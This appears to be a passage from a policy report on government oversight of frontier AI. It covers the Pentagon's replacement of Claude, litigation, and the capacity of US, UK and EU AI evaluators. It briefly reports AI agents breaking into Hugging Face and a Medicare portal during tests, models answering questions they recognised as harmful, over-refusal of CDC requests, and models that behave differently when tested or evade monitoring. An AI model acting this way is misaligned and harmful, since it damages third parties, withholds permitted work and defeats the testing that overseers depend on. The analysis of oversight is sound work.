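### How the Pentagon came to rely on Claude

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* In July 2025, the department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, as Biddle reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Anthropic was still the department's only supplier for classified work at that point.

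Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of what followed. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions. Amodei argued that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing.

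In early January 2026, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic then asked Palantir, the defence technology company that hosts Anthropic's model Claude inside military networks, whether Claude had been used in the raid. Anthropic has described the question as routine. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, took it as a hint that the model might fail or refuse in the next operation. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) quotes him describing the leadership's shock at being "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

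On 24 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. He threatened either to label the company a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential. Invoking the Act would imply that Claude was too important to lose, which is hard to reconcile with labelling it too dangerous to keep.

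Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving those already using it, like the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He made the designation formal on 3 March. An internal memorandum then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The government still wanted Anthropic's help during the phase-out, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful.

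Civilian agencies stopped using Claude much faster than the military did. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services told staff to work out what depended on Claude only after the president had ordered them to stop using it. The Pentagon kept using the model while fighting a war with Iran, in which AI was helping to identify potential targets.

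### How long the switch took

In March, people inside the Pentagon disagreed widely about how hard it would be to replace Claude. MeriTalk's *DOD CTO Predicts Minimal Disruption in Anthropic Exit* reported that Michael expected little disruption because the department was already adopting alternatives. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) reported that people who worked with the model expected the switch to be difficult.

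Both had a point, because installing a new model is only part of the work of replacing one. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installation was simple. But staff had to remove each connection to other software separately, and any replacement needed to pass strict security reviews. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Staff who had learned to catch Claude's mistakes would also have to learn the new model's.

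On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on classified networks, Martin reports in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026). In June it was still testing possible replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The 90% figure comes from Michael, whom Vincent quotes in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Michael also said that the work on Maven, the military's main targeting platform, had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of September.

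The 180 days ran out at the start of September, so the department missed its own deadline. If it finished when Michael expected, the switch took about seven months, far closer to the official plan than to the users' 18 months. But Michael was reporting on a switch he had predicted would be easy. He did not say whether the 90% referred to systems, users or amount of work, and the remaining 10% may well have been the hardest part.

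A later switch could be harder, because the Pentagon had advantages in this dispute that it might not have again. It had signed contracts with three of Anthropic's rivals seven months before the dispute came to a head, and it kept a working model throughout. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a move to another supplier. A department that reached Claude through Anthropic's own servers, or faced a hostile supplier, would have had less time to switch.

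The military was also using AI in a fairly limited way. Kahn described Claude as more like a chatbot added to existing software than an agent acting by itself. In September, an official complained to Vincent that the department's unclassified AI platform, GenAI.mil, still offered no way to build agents. With Claude at home, the official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. Replacing a chatbot mostly requires approvals and retraining, but replacing thousands of agents that handle logistics or payments would mean rebuilding the processes they run. Seven months is therefore probably a low estimate for a government that uses AI more deeply, unless it keeps several approved suppliers ready.

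### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The procurement law that Hegseth cited concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued only that it could not trust the company. Lin also struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

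According to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026), Michael announced a week later that Anthropic was still a designated risk. He relied on the second designation, made under a 2018 law on supply chain security. Challenges to that designation go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which had refused in April to suspend the designation. On 25 September, the judges upheld it two to one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

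At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had suggested that a model's unpredictability and the government's distrust of its maker might be enough to justify the label, Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every frontier model is unpredictable, so by that reasoning the Pentagon could exclude any developer it distrusted.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request a week later, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels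 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open that month.

These cases will affect the size of the sanction (*s*) much more than the cost of imposing it (*c*). Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic, and that alone put at risk an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. But Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the designation could lead to cancelled contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. If Anthropic ultimately wins, the government will still be able to switch suppliers but will lose much of its power to make a refusal expensive.

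### Replacing a developer is easier than compelling it

The government's supporters think the Pentagon was right to assert itself. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues that a company cannot become embedded in military systems and also keep "a private veto over lawful operations". AFPI filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

Anthropic had less than a veto, because its limits existed only in the contract and it could neither see the department's prompts nor block them. However, a developer's training choices remain in the model after delivery. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. Michael's fear that a model might refuse at a bad moment was reasonable, though there was no real danger of Anthropic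 switching it off in the middle of an operation.

The dispute shows that a state can punish a developer while it can still turn to that developer's rivals. Scientific American reports that OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. Ma reports that Michael said on a podcast in March that he wanted all the leading developers on the same terms because "I need redundancy". In September, Michael said that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, since any single developer might fall behind.

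The Pentagon did not get what it wanted from Anthropic, which kept both of its limits. Stead and Hobbs define power as securing an outcome against resistance, and the government secured its outcome by going elsewhere. Switching suppliers works for a customer, but it would not work for a regulator that needs one particular developer to stop doing something dangerous.

The government also soon wanted Anthropic's next product. In April, Anthropic announced a programme to use its new model, Mythos, for cyber defence. Judge Lin cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it less than two months after the president wrote that the government did not need the company's technology. Suppliers that are interchangeable for summarising documents may not be interchangeable for finding software flaws once one supplier's model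 is better at it.

The rivals are also not fully independent of one another. After a backlash from staff and the public, OpenAI added surveillance limits much like those Anthropic had fought for, according to Scientific American. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic. If the same objection could spread through the workforces of all seven suppliers, the government would have fewer than seven independent options.

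### What the Pentagon still did not own

Whether the department reduced its dependence or only moved it depends on which measure one looks at:

| Measure | January 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models on classified networks | Claude | At least ChatGPT and Grok, with most work moved off Claude |
| Switching time | Untested | About seven months, if the move finished on schedule |
| Owner of the Maven platform | Palantir | Palantir |
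| Developers' limits on use | Two in Anthropic's terms | Apparently looser overall |
| Work that could continue with no frontier model | Not known | Not known |

Toh and Mullins, in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026), doubt that the department gained as much as Michael claimed. They wrote on 26 October that it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement for Claude. They also say that the military was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems, but they link to two articles from March to support this, which are weak evidence against Michael's September figure. Their doubt about the quality of the replacements is harder to dismiss. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster, but this is one official's account of what users told him, not a measured comparison.

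The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to speed up the use of AI in military intelligence, with Google as its main partner. Google withdrew a year later after thousands of employees protested, and Palantir took over. The resulting Maven Smart System uses data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web to recommend targets. Taxpayers funded its development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. The system includes language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others.

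That makes the models easier to replace than the platform. The department moved Maven's work off Claude within months while keeping Palantir's platform. If the dispute were with Palantir, officials would have to move the data and targeting tools and retrain everyone who uses them. They might also have to build or buy a new platform first. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own capacity to run key parts of this system, especially the data, and accept higher costs at first. Unlike adding another chatbot, this would reduce dependence on every supplier at once.

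The Pentagon has been adding AI suppliers for unclassified work. Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August, as Vincent reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). The Pentagon's reliance on AI in general may also be growing. One official told Vincent that staff could not bring a product into the official's office unless they had run it through AI at least once. If enough managers require this, fewer people will remember how to do the work without AI.

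### Governments that buy from abroad

Most governments have no frontier AI developer of their own. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), tracks 185 government projects to build national AI capacity. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or about half of all infrastructure and model projects, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects.

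Abu Dhabi shows that a rich government can buy AI infrastructure without controlling it. The emirate wants its government to be the first in the world to run fully on AI by 2027. Its Department of Government Enablement sponsors a $3.54 billion AI cloud for public bodies and regulated industries, which keeps sensitive data inside the emirate. Oracle operates this cloud with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. Abu Dhabi would still depend on these two companies even if it could choose freely among AI models.

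A government that relies on a foreign AI developer also depends on that developer's home government. In June, the US government alone made the decision when its Commerce Department used export controls to block access to new Anthropic models. Switching to another American developer would not have protected a foreign buyer if the controls had covered both companies.

Governments can reduce this dependence by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Of the 25 national model projects that disclose which existing model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama. Neither Meta nor Washington can remotely withdraw a copy that a ministry runs on its own machines, so a ministry that was cut off would lose only later versions. CNAS also finds that the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% after April 2026. This suggests that dependence is falling,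 although some of these projects may have undisclosed partners.

### How dependence does on the five tests

Overseers can have a long time to respond to dependence on one developer, but they may waste most of it. Claude became the only model on classified networks in late 2024. By Michael's account, the Pentagon's leaders grasped the danger only in January 2026, and the move away took until at least September. More than half of those nearly two years passed before anyone senior reacted. A legislature that required departments to report every critical function with a single approved supplier could have saved about a year.

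Governments announce large AI contracts but rarely publish the terms. Biddle's outlet, The Intercept, had to sue to obtain more than 400 pages of contract documents from the four Pentagon deals, and many were heavily redacted. Legislators and auditors have a better chance than journalists of seeing the terms, because they can make access a condition of funding.

Relying on a few suppliers is common even when oversight is sound, so it is weak evidence of a decisive gap. Toh and Mullins note that the American defence industry had already consolidated into a few dominant firms after the Cold War. A rarer and more worrying sign would be a government that keeps exempting a supplier from penalties because it cannot manage without that supplier. The Pentagon's six-month phase-out was a mild case of this, and a second or third extension would be much stronger evidence.

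The estimates are easy to slant. Officials who ordered a switch have reason to understate its difficulty, users who like the old model have reason to exaggerate it, and suppliers can do either as it suits them. An auditor could help by running unannounced rehearsals in which staff move a function to the second supplier, then work for a day with no frontier model. Timing the move would replace the "not known" in the last row of the table with a measurement.

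This sign does best on the fifth test, telling lost capacity from lack of will, because it comes closest to measuring *c* directly. The Pentagon plainly had the will to drop Anthropic and still needed months to do it. When a minister declines to act against a supplier, an observer can compare how long the ministry would need to switch with how long it could cope without that supplier. If switching takes seven months and the ministry could cope for two, it could hardly act, whatever reasons the minister gives.

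## Regulators' ability to evaluate AI systems

A government able to punish a developer still has to find out when the developer has done something wrong. Company accounts and power demand show roughly how many chips a developer has, but not whether its newest model can help someone make a nerve agent or hack a power company. Somebody has to test the model, or at least check the developer's reported tests. The chance that overseers detect a violation (*d* in the deterrence condition) depends heavily on whether a public body can do this.

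In the United States, a small centre inside the Commerce Department is responsible for evaluating AI systems. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by late October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026 it had voluntary agreements with five developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations, on a budget of about $15 million. By November it had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent director, and two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The government itself caused most of this decline, so the decline is poor evidence that developers have outgrown their overseers. But it left Congress and the public knowing much less about the strongest models.

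### What an evaluator has to do

An evaluator first needs access to the model, preferably without the safeguards that keep ordinary users from getting dangerous answers. Those safeguards may hide a model's ability to explain how to make a toxin, for example, and someone may later find a way around them.

The evaluator then has to run tests that show what the model can do. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that this increasingly depends on scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in many steps. Testers have to try several set-ups to find the one in which the model performs best. They also have to read hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, used brute force, or failed because the question was faulty.

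Regulators have to interpret even a sound score. DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI developed with CAISSI, has 600 questions about work that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that about 30 frontier models were generally 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. The models often recognised a question as potentially harmful and answered it anyway. An official needs more than the percentage to decide whether 67% is enough to help a novice make a weapon.

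Finally, the findings have to reach someone who can act on them before the developer releases the model. After release, a fix may mean withdrawing a product that customers already rely on, and a model that people can download cannot be withdrawn.

Overseers can measure each of these tasks, although the public record for CAISSI is thin:

| Task | Measure | CAISSI by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Get access | Share of frontier models seen before release | Unknown |
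| Run the right tests | Depth of access | Developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Interpret the results | Share of company safety claims independently reproduced | Unknown |
| Publish or act | Share of findings published, or followed by a change to the model | Publication halted in June |
| Finish before release | Days of access | Up to 30 under a June executive order |
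| All of these | Serious incidents the evaluator learned of late | Unknown |

Access, testing and interpretation multiply together. Let *a* be the share of frontier models that evaluators see in time, *b* the chance that their tests expose a violation in a model they see, and *r* the chance that they read the result correctly. For violations that only testing can reveal,

*d* = *a* × *b* × *r*.

If *a* is 0.8, *b* is 0.7 and *r* is 0.9, then *d* is about 0.5, as in the earlier deterrence example. Overseers in that example needed *d* above 0.83 to succeed through better detection alone. Perfect tests would not raise *d* that high, because overseers would still see only 80% of the models. The true value of *d* would be even lower if developers held back the models most likely to fail.

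*b* is the hardest of the three to estimate, because violations that the tests miss don't appear in the results. A separate team could help by planting known faults in a model without telling the evaluators. If the evaluators found 14 of 20, *b* would be roughly 0.7 for faults of that kind, though probably lower for faults nobody thought to plant.

News of incidents, even when it arrives late, reveals problems that testing missed. In the summer of 2026, during a test of its hacking skills, a system running OpenAI's models broke into the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, notes that Hugging Face had already found and stopped the break-in, and that OpenAI took another five days to trace it to its own test. An evaluator that relied on OpenAI for news would have learned of the break-in after Hugging Face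 did. Similarly, Australia's government learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June.

### How CAISSI fell silent

CAISI's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says the agreements allow testing before and after release, including in classified settings.

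The count of more than 40 evaluations comes from that announcement. It includes tests of some unreleased models, but apparently also tests done after release, so it doesn't show what share of frontier models CAISI tested before release. Meta was not one of the five developers, although it had the fourth-largest supply of compute among the American developers that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025. Taylor lists Meta alongside OpenAI and Anthropic as a developer whose system hacked a third party during testing that summer.

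Taylor, who helped set up the centre in 2023, writes that its evaluators should have worked inside and alongside the frontier developers, but that the team had neither the funding nor the access. He says this has not changed, while the models have become considerably more capable.

In early June the administration told the centre to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The officials described it as a pause while the government implemented a new executive order, and were also worried that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre was expected to keep testing and share its results inside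 the government.

President Trump had signed the order, number 14409, on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a classified test of models' hacking abilities and lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are powerful enough to be "covered". Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a covered model with other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. Nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models. Commerce, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISSI was already doing.

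According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), this arrangement could miss something if a major developer declines to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. One agency also both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The NSA had also reportedly begun using Mythos, which makes it a customer of one of the companies whose models it assesses.

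CAISI had little influence even when it tested a model. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the Commerce Department's export controls took them offline in June. But the decision to impose the controls came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the test results apparently counted for little. Nobody in the government or at the developers is legally required to listen to CAISI.

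CAISI also kept losing directors. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quoted his successor, Chris Fall, in early May. Fall resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026).

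Some members of Congress objected to the silence. In a letter dated 26 June, Senator Budd's office (2026) asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. Budd, a Republican, supported the NSA's role but argued that published findings help outside researchers. He added that the centre had warned American businesses in its reports about security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. More questions from Congress followed in August.

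The silence had not ended by 8 November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The story is also the source for the White House reporting line. It relies on two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics told the AP that the administration might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

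The second view would be easier to accept if the White House had been open about its own testing plans. In August it finalised the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but it had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That month it reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for records, but it later declined to produce key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

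If internal testing really did continue after the halt, the White House may know as much about frontier models as it did in May. But Senate committees, judges and state regulators depended on what the centre published, so they now know less and their *d* has fallen.

### $15 million against $50 billion

CAISI's $15 million budget for the 2026 fiscal year consists of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The AP's figure of $10 million excludes the loan. The $15 million is 0.03% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

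This ratio shows how easily a developer could outbid the government for people and chips. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for about 43 of them, with nothing left for computing. But the ratio is a poor measure of competence. Most of OpenAI's compute goes to developing models and running them for customers, and an evaluator doesn't need to do either on a similar scale, just as bank examiners don't need as much capital as a bank. According to Transformer, CAISI is also widely thought to have some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning language models at OpenAI.

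The cost of the job is a better yardstick. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year for a minimal version of its work, and $84 million for all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. By that standard, it had 18% of what it needed. IFP's percentages imply that about $5.7 million of the $84 million would go to computing, roughly what OpenAI planned to spend in an hour. An evaluator can apparently do a lot with a tiny fraction of a developer's resources, if developers give it access.

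IFP was arguing for a bigger budget, and it checked its estimates against staffing at similar bodies rather than measuring how many dangerous models evaluators would catch with a given budget. Still, the administration also seems to think $15 million is too little, since it asked Congress for $27 million for 2027. IFP notes that officials prepared this request before Mythos came out.

### How the UK and the EU compare

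The UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISSI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The AP puts the funding ratio at about eight to one because it leaves out CAISSI's loan. Both ratios imply that the UK institute's budget is roughly $80–90 million a year, close to what IFP thinks CAISSI needs. In October 2026, the British government promised the institute another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

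There is more public evidence of the British institute's competence than of CAISSI's, which overseers mostly have to take on trust. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none discovered by CAISSI. This comparison may be a little unfair to CAISSI, which does some of its testing in classified settings and might have reported flaws that the companies did not credit publicly.

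In one study, the UK's AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If an evaluator finds a dangerous hacking ability in a closed model today, regulators may have at most about half a year to act before anyone can download a model with a similar ability.

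Closeness to the government does not seem to have silenced the UK institute, which is part of the science ministry and whose chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. So the White House reporting line is less worrying on its own than in combination with the publication halt. The UK institute's main weakness is that, like CAISSI, it has no regulatory powers. If a developer stopped cooperating, the institute would have to ask ministers or Parliament for help.

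Of the three evaluators, only the EU's AI Office has powers designed for a developer that does not want its model tested. Under the EU AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or when a developer's documents are not enough to judge whether it has complied. It can demand access to the model, including the source code. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

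Regulators need skilled staff to use those powers. The Commission said in 2025 that the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but they also write guidance, support research and promote the use of AI in Europe. That year the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of safety-testing work.

| | CAISSI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Less than a third of the UK's | More than three times CAISSI's | More than 125 in 2025, across all its tasks |
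| Budget | About $15 million in 2026 | Roughly $80–90 million a year, before October's increase | About €9 million in testing contracts offered in 2025 |
| Legal right to test models | No | No | Yes, with fines for refusal |
| Published work | Halted in June 2026 | Test results and research | Mainly guidance, including a 2025 code of practice |

A developer that wants to cooperate would probably get the most useful testing from the British institute. If a developer refused, a European inspector could insist on seeing the model, but this would help only if the AI Office had someone who knew what to look for. By late 2026, no government had combined strong testing capacity with a legal right of access, although it is possible to have both.

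### Tests wear out

Even an evaluator with money and access has to keep replacing its tests. Once the best models get nearly everything right on a test, their scores can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. A test can also fail earlier if its questions get into training data, because a high score then reflects practice on the test rather than ability. Max Fenkell, who runs government relations at Scale, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests in this way. Scale therefore held back DualChem's data.

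IFP is more optimistic. Its $84 million cost estimate assumes that test suites can run for many years before they need major updates, so CAISSI could later move its engineers to other work. This seems doubtful for frontier models. Taylor describes an industry that ships a new product every six months, and the best scores on DualChem were already around 67% when Scale announced it. If tests last two years instead of ten, CAISSI can't reassign the engineers and the estimate may be too low.

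Keeping tests secret helps them stay useful for longer but makes it harder for outsiders to check the evaluator's work. Taylor wants CAISSI to publish a tier of tests alongside the classified ones, and responds to the worry that this would help adversaries by noting that the cryptographic algorithms protecting federal systems are public. The comparison is imperfect because a model can train on published tests, whereas a cipher stays secure even when everyone knows how it works. An evaluator could get much of the benefit of both secrecy and openness by publishing its methods and overall scores but keeping the questions private.

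Some properties of AI systems are hard to test however much money a regulator has. IFP describes detecting backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) and measuring resistance to attack as open research problems. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so good behaviour during an evaluation does not guarantee good behaviour afterwards.

Timing also limits evaluation. Taylor compares AI evaluation to testing a computer chip only at the end of the production line, which shows that the chip has failed but not which step went wrong, so chipmakers measure at every stage. If a developer releases a model every six months and shares it with evaluators for 30 days, they see it for about a sixth of the cycle. By then the developer has already made most of the decisions the evaluators might have wanted to change.

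### Using AI and outside testers

Evaluators can automate some of this work by using AI to read the hundreds of pages of reasoning, write new questions as old ones stop being useful, and try thousands of attacks on a model. This could make a staff of 40 far more productive, and it is the best reason to think that evaluation might keep pace with development without a budget as large as the developers'.

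AI helps most where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Taylor's example is an unreleased OpenAI model that solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with proofs that anyone can download and check by machine in minutes. A claim that a model will not help a terrorist comes with no such proof. An AI assistant could still search for counterexamples, but it might have the same blind spots as the model it was testing, especially if both came from the same developer.

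Evaluators would also have to get these assistants from the companies they are checking. According to IFP, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. An evaluator without access would be testing new models with older tools while the developer used its best model for its own work.

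Hiring outside testers can give a government skills it lacks. Scale built DualChem under a research agreement with CAISSI, and Fenkell says Scale could do the same in any field the government chose. The government picked chemistry and kept the power to decide what the results meant, which seems a sensible division of labour.

The administration's other plan gives developers more control. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). In December the same six (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The pledges are also voluntary, so a company that disliked its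 auditor's findings could presumably hire a different auditor next year.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims for AI still rely "entirely" on companies' own tests or on vendors they choose. That is too strong, given the British institute's findings, but it describes the accord's auditors well. The federation proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by fees from companies that opt in, to accredit auditors and assign them to developers. It separately proposes, for the June executive order, that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the government's classified tests. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money.

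Who assigns and pays the auditor probably matters more than whether the auditor is a civil servant. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, has proposed a standards body funded by the frontier developers, modelled on the one that American brokerage firms fund to police themselves. Taylor objects that this would put the measurement inside the institutions being measured. A compulsory levy could reduce the problem if developers could not choose their own examiners or stop paying after a bad result.

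### Evaluation capacity as a warning sign

Evaluation capacity can give early warning, but governments lose it much faster than they rebuild it. One instruction stopped CAISI from publishing. A large budget increase takes far longer. IFP considers the president's fiscal year 2028 budget request the executive's most powerful tool for securing one, but that year begins in October 2027, about 18 months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The government would then still have to hire people and build the tests. If overseers wait until an evaluator has visibly failed, they may have no good evaluator for one or two generations of models.

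Outsiders can easily see budgets, vacancies and legal powers, but it is much harder for them to see whether the tests work, which matters more. The publication halt made this worse. Legislators could ask for the measures in the table above without requesting classified results. For example, disclosing how many frontier models were released in a year, and how many of them CAISSI saw at least 30 days before release, would reveal nothing about how to build a weapon.

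Small budgets are common among regulators, but it is much rarer for a government to stop its evaluator from publishing, lose two directors in four months and withhold its testing framework after agreeing to disclose documents. All three events resulted from the White House's wish to control AI testing more closely, so they are not independent warnings.

Developers can influence several of the measures because they decide which models to submit under a voluntary agreement, how long to share them and which auditor to hire. Evaluators also have reasons to look busy, and a count of 40 evaluations could include both quick checks and months-long studies. The share of company safety claims that outsiders have reproduced is harder to inflate, particularly if the evaluator picks the claims at random.

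Most of the American weakness in 2026 came from a lack of political will. IFP's full programme would cost about as much as one F-35 fighter jet, and Congress could fund it and give CAISI a legal right of access. Transformer describes draft bills that would raise the centre's funding to $20 million or $100 million, and OpenAI had also asked for a stronger centre. A loss of capacity would be evident if an evaluator with $84 million, full access and good staff kept missing faults that another team had planted, and missed more of them with each generation of models.

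## The lead that developers hold in unreleased systems

Even an excellent evaluator can test only the models it knows about. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, and may never release some of them. Their staff use these models to write code and run experiments for the next generation. A regulator that compares its own abilities with the best public model may therefore underestimate how far it is behind developers.

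The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thinks AI's help with the research explains most of the increase. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't verify much of the assessment.

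### Two quantities to track

The access delay, *D*, is the time between the day a developer's staff start using a model in their work and the day an overseer can first run it. The speed-up, *k*, is the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate before AI contributed much to research. While the overseer waits, the developer keeps improving its models, so the progress that the overseer cannot see is roughly

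hidden lead = *k* × *D*,

in months of progress at the old rate. With a delay of four months and no speed-up, the hidden lead is four months. If AI doubles the pace of research, the same delay hides eight months of progress, and overseers would need access after two months to get back to where they were.

Developers do not appear to publish the dates needed to calculate *D*. The voluntary 30-day window in the June executive order doesn't help, because staff could use a model for half a year before the window opens. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its monitoring, but a description gives overseers much less than access would.

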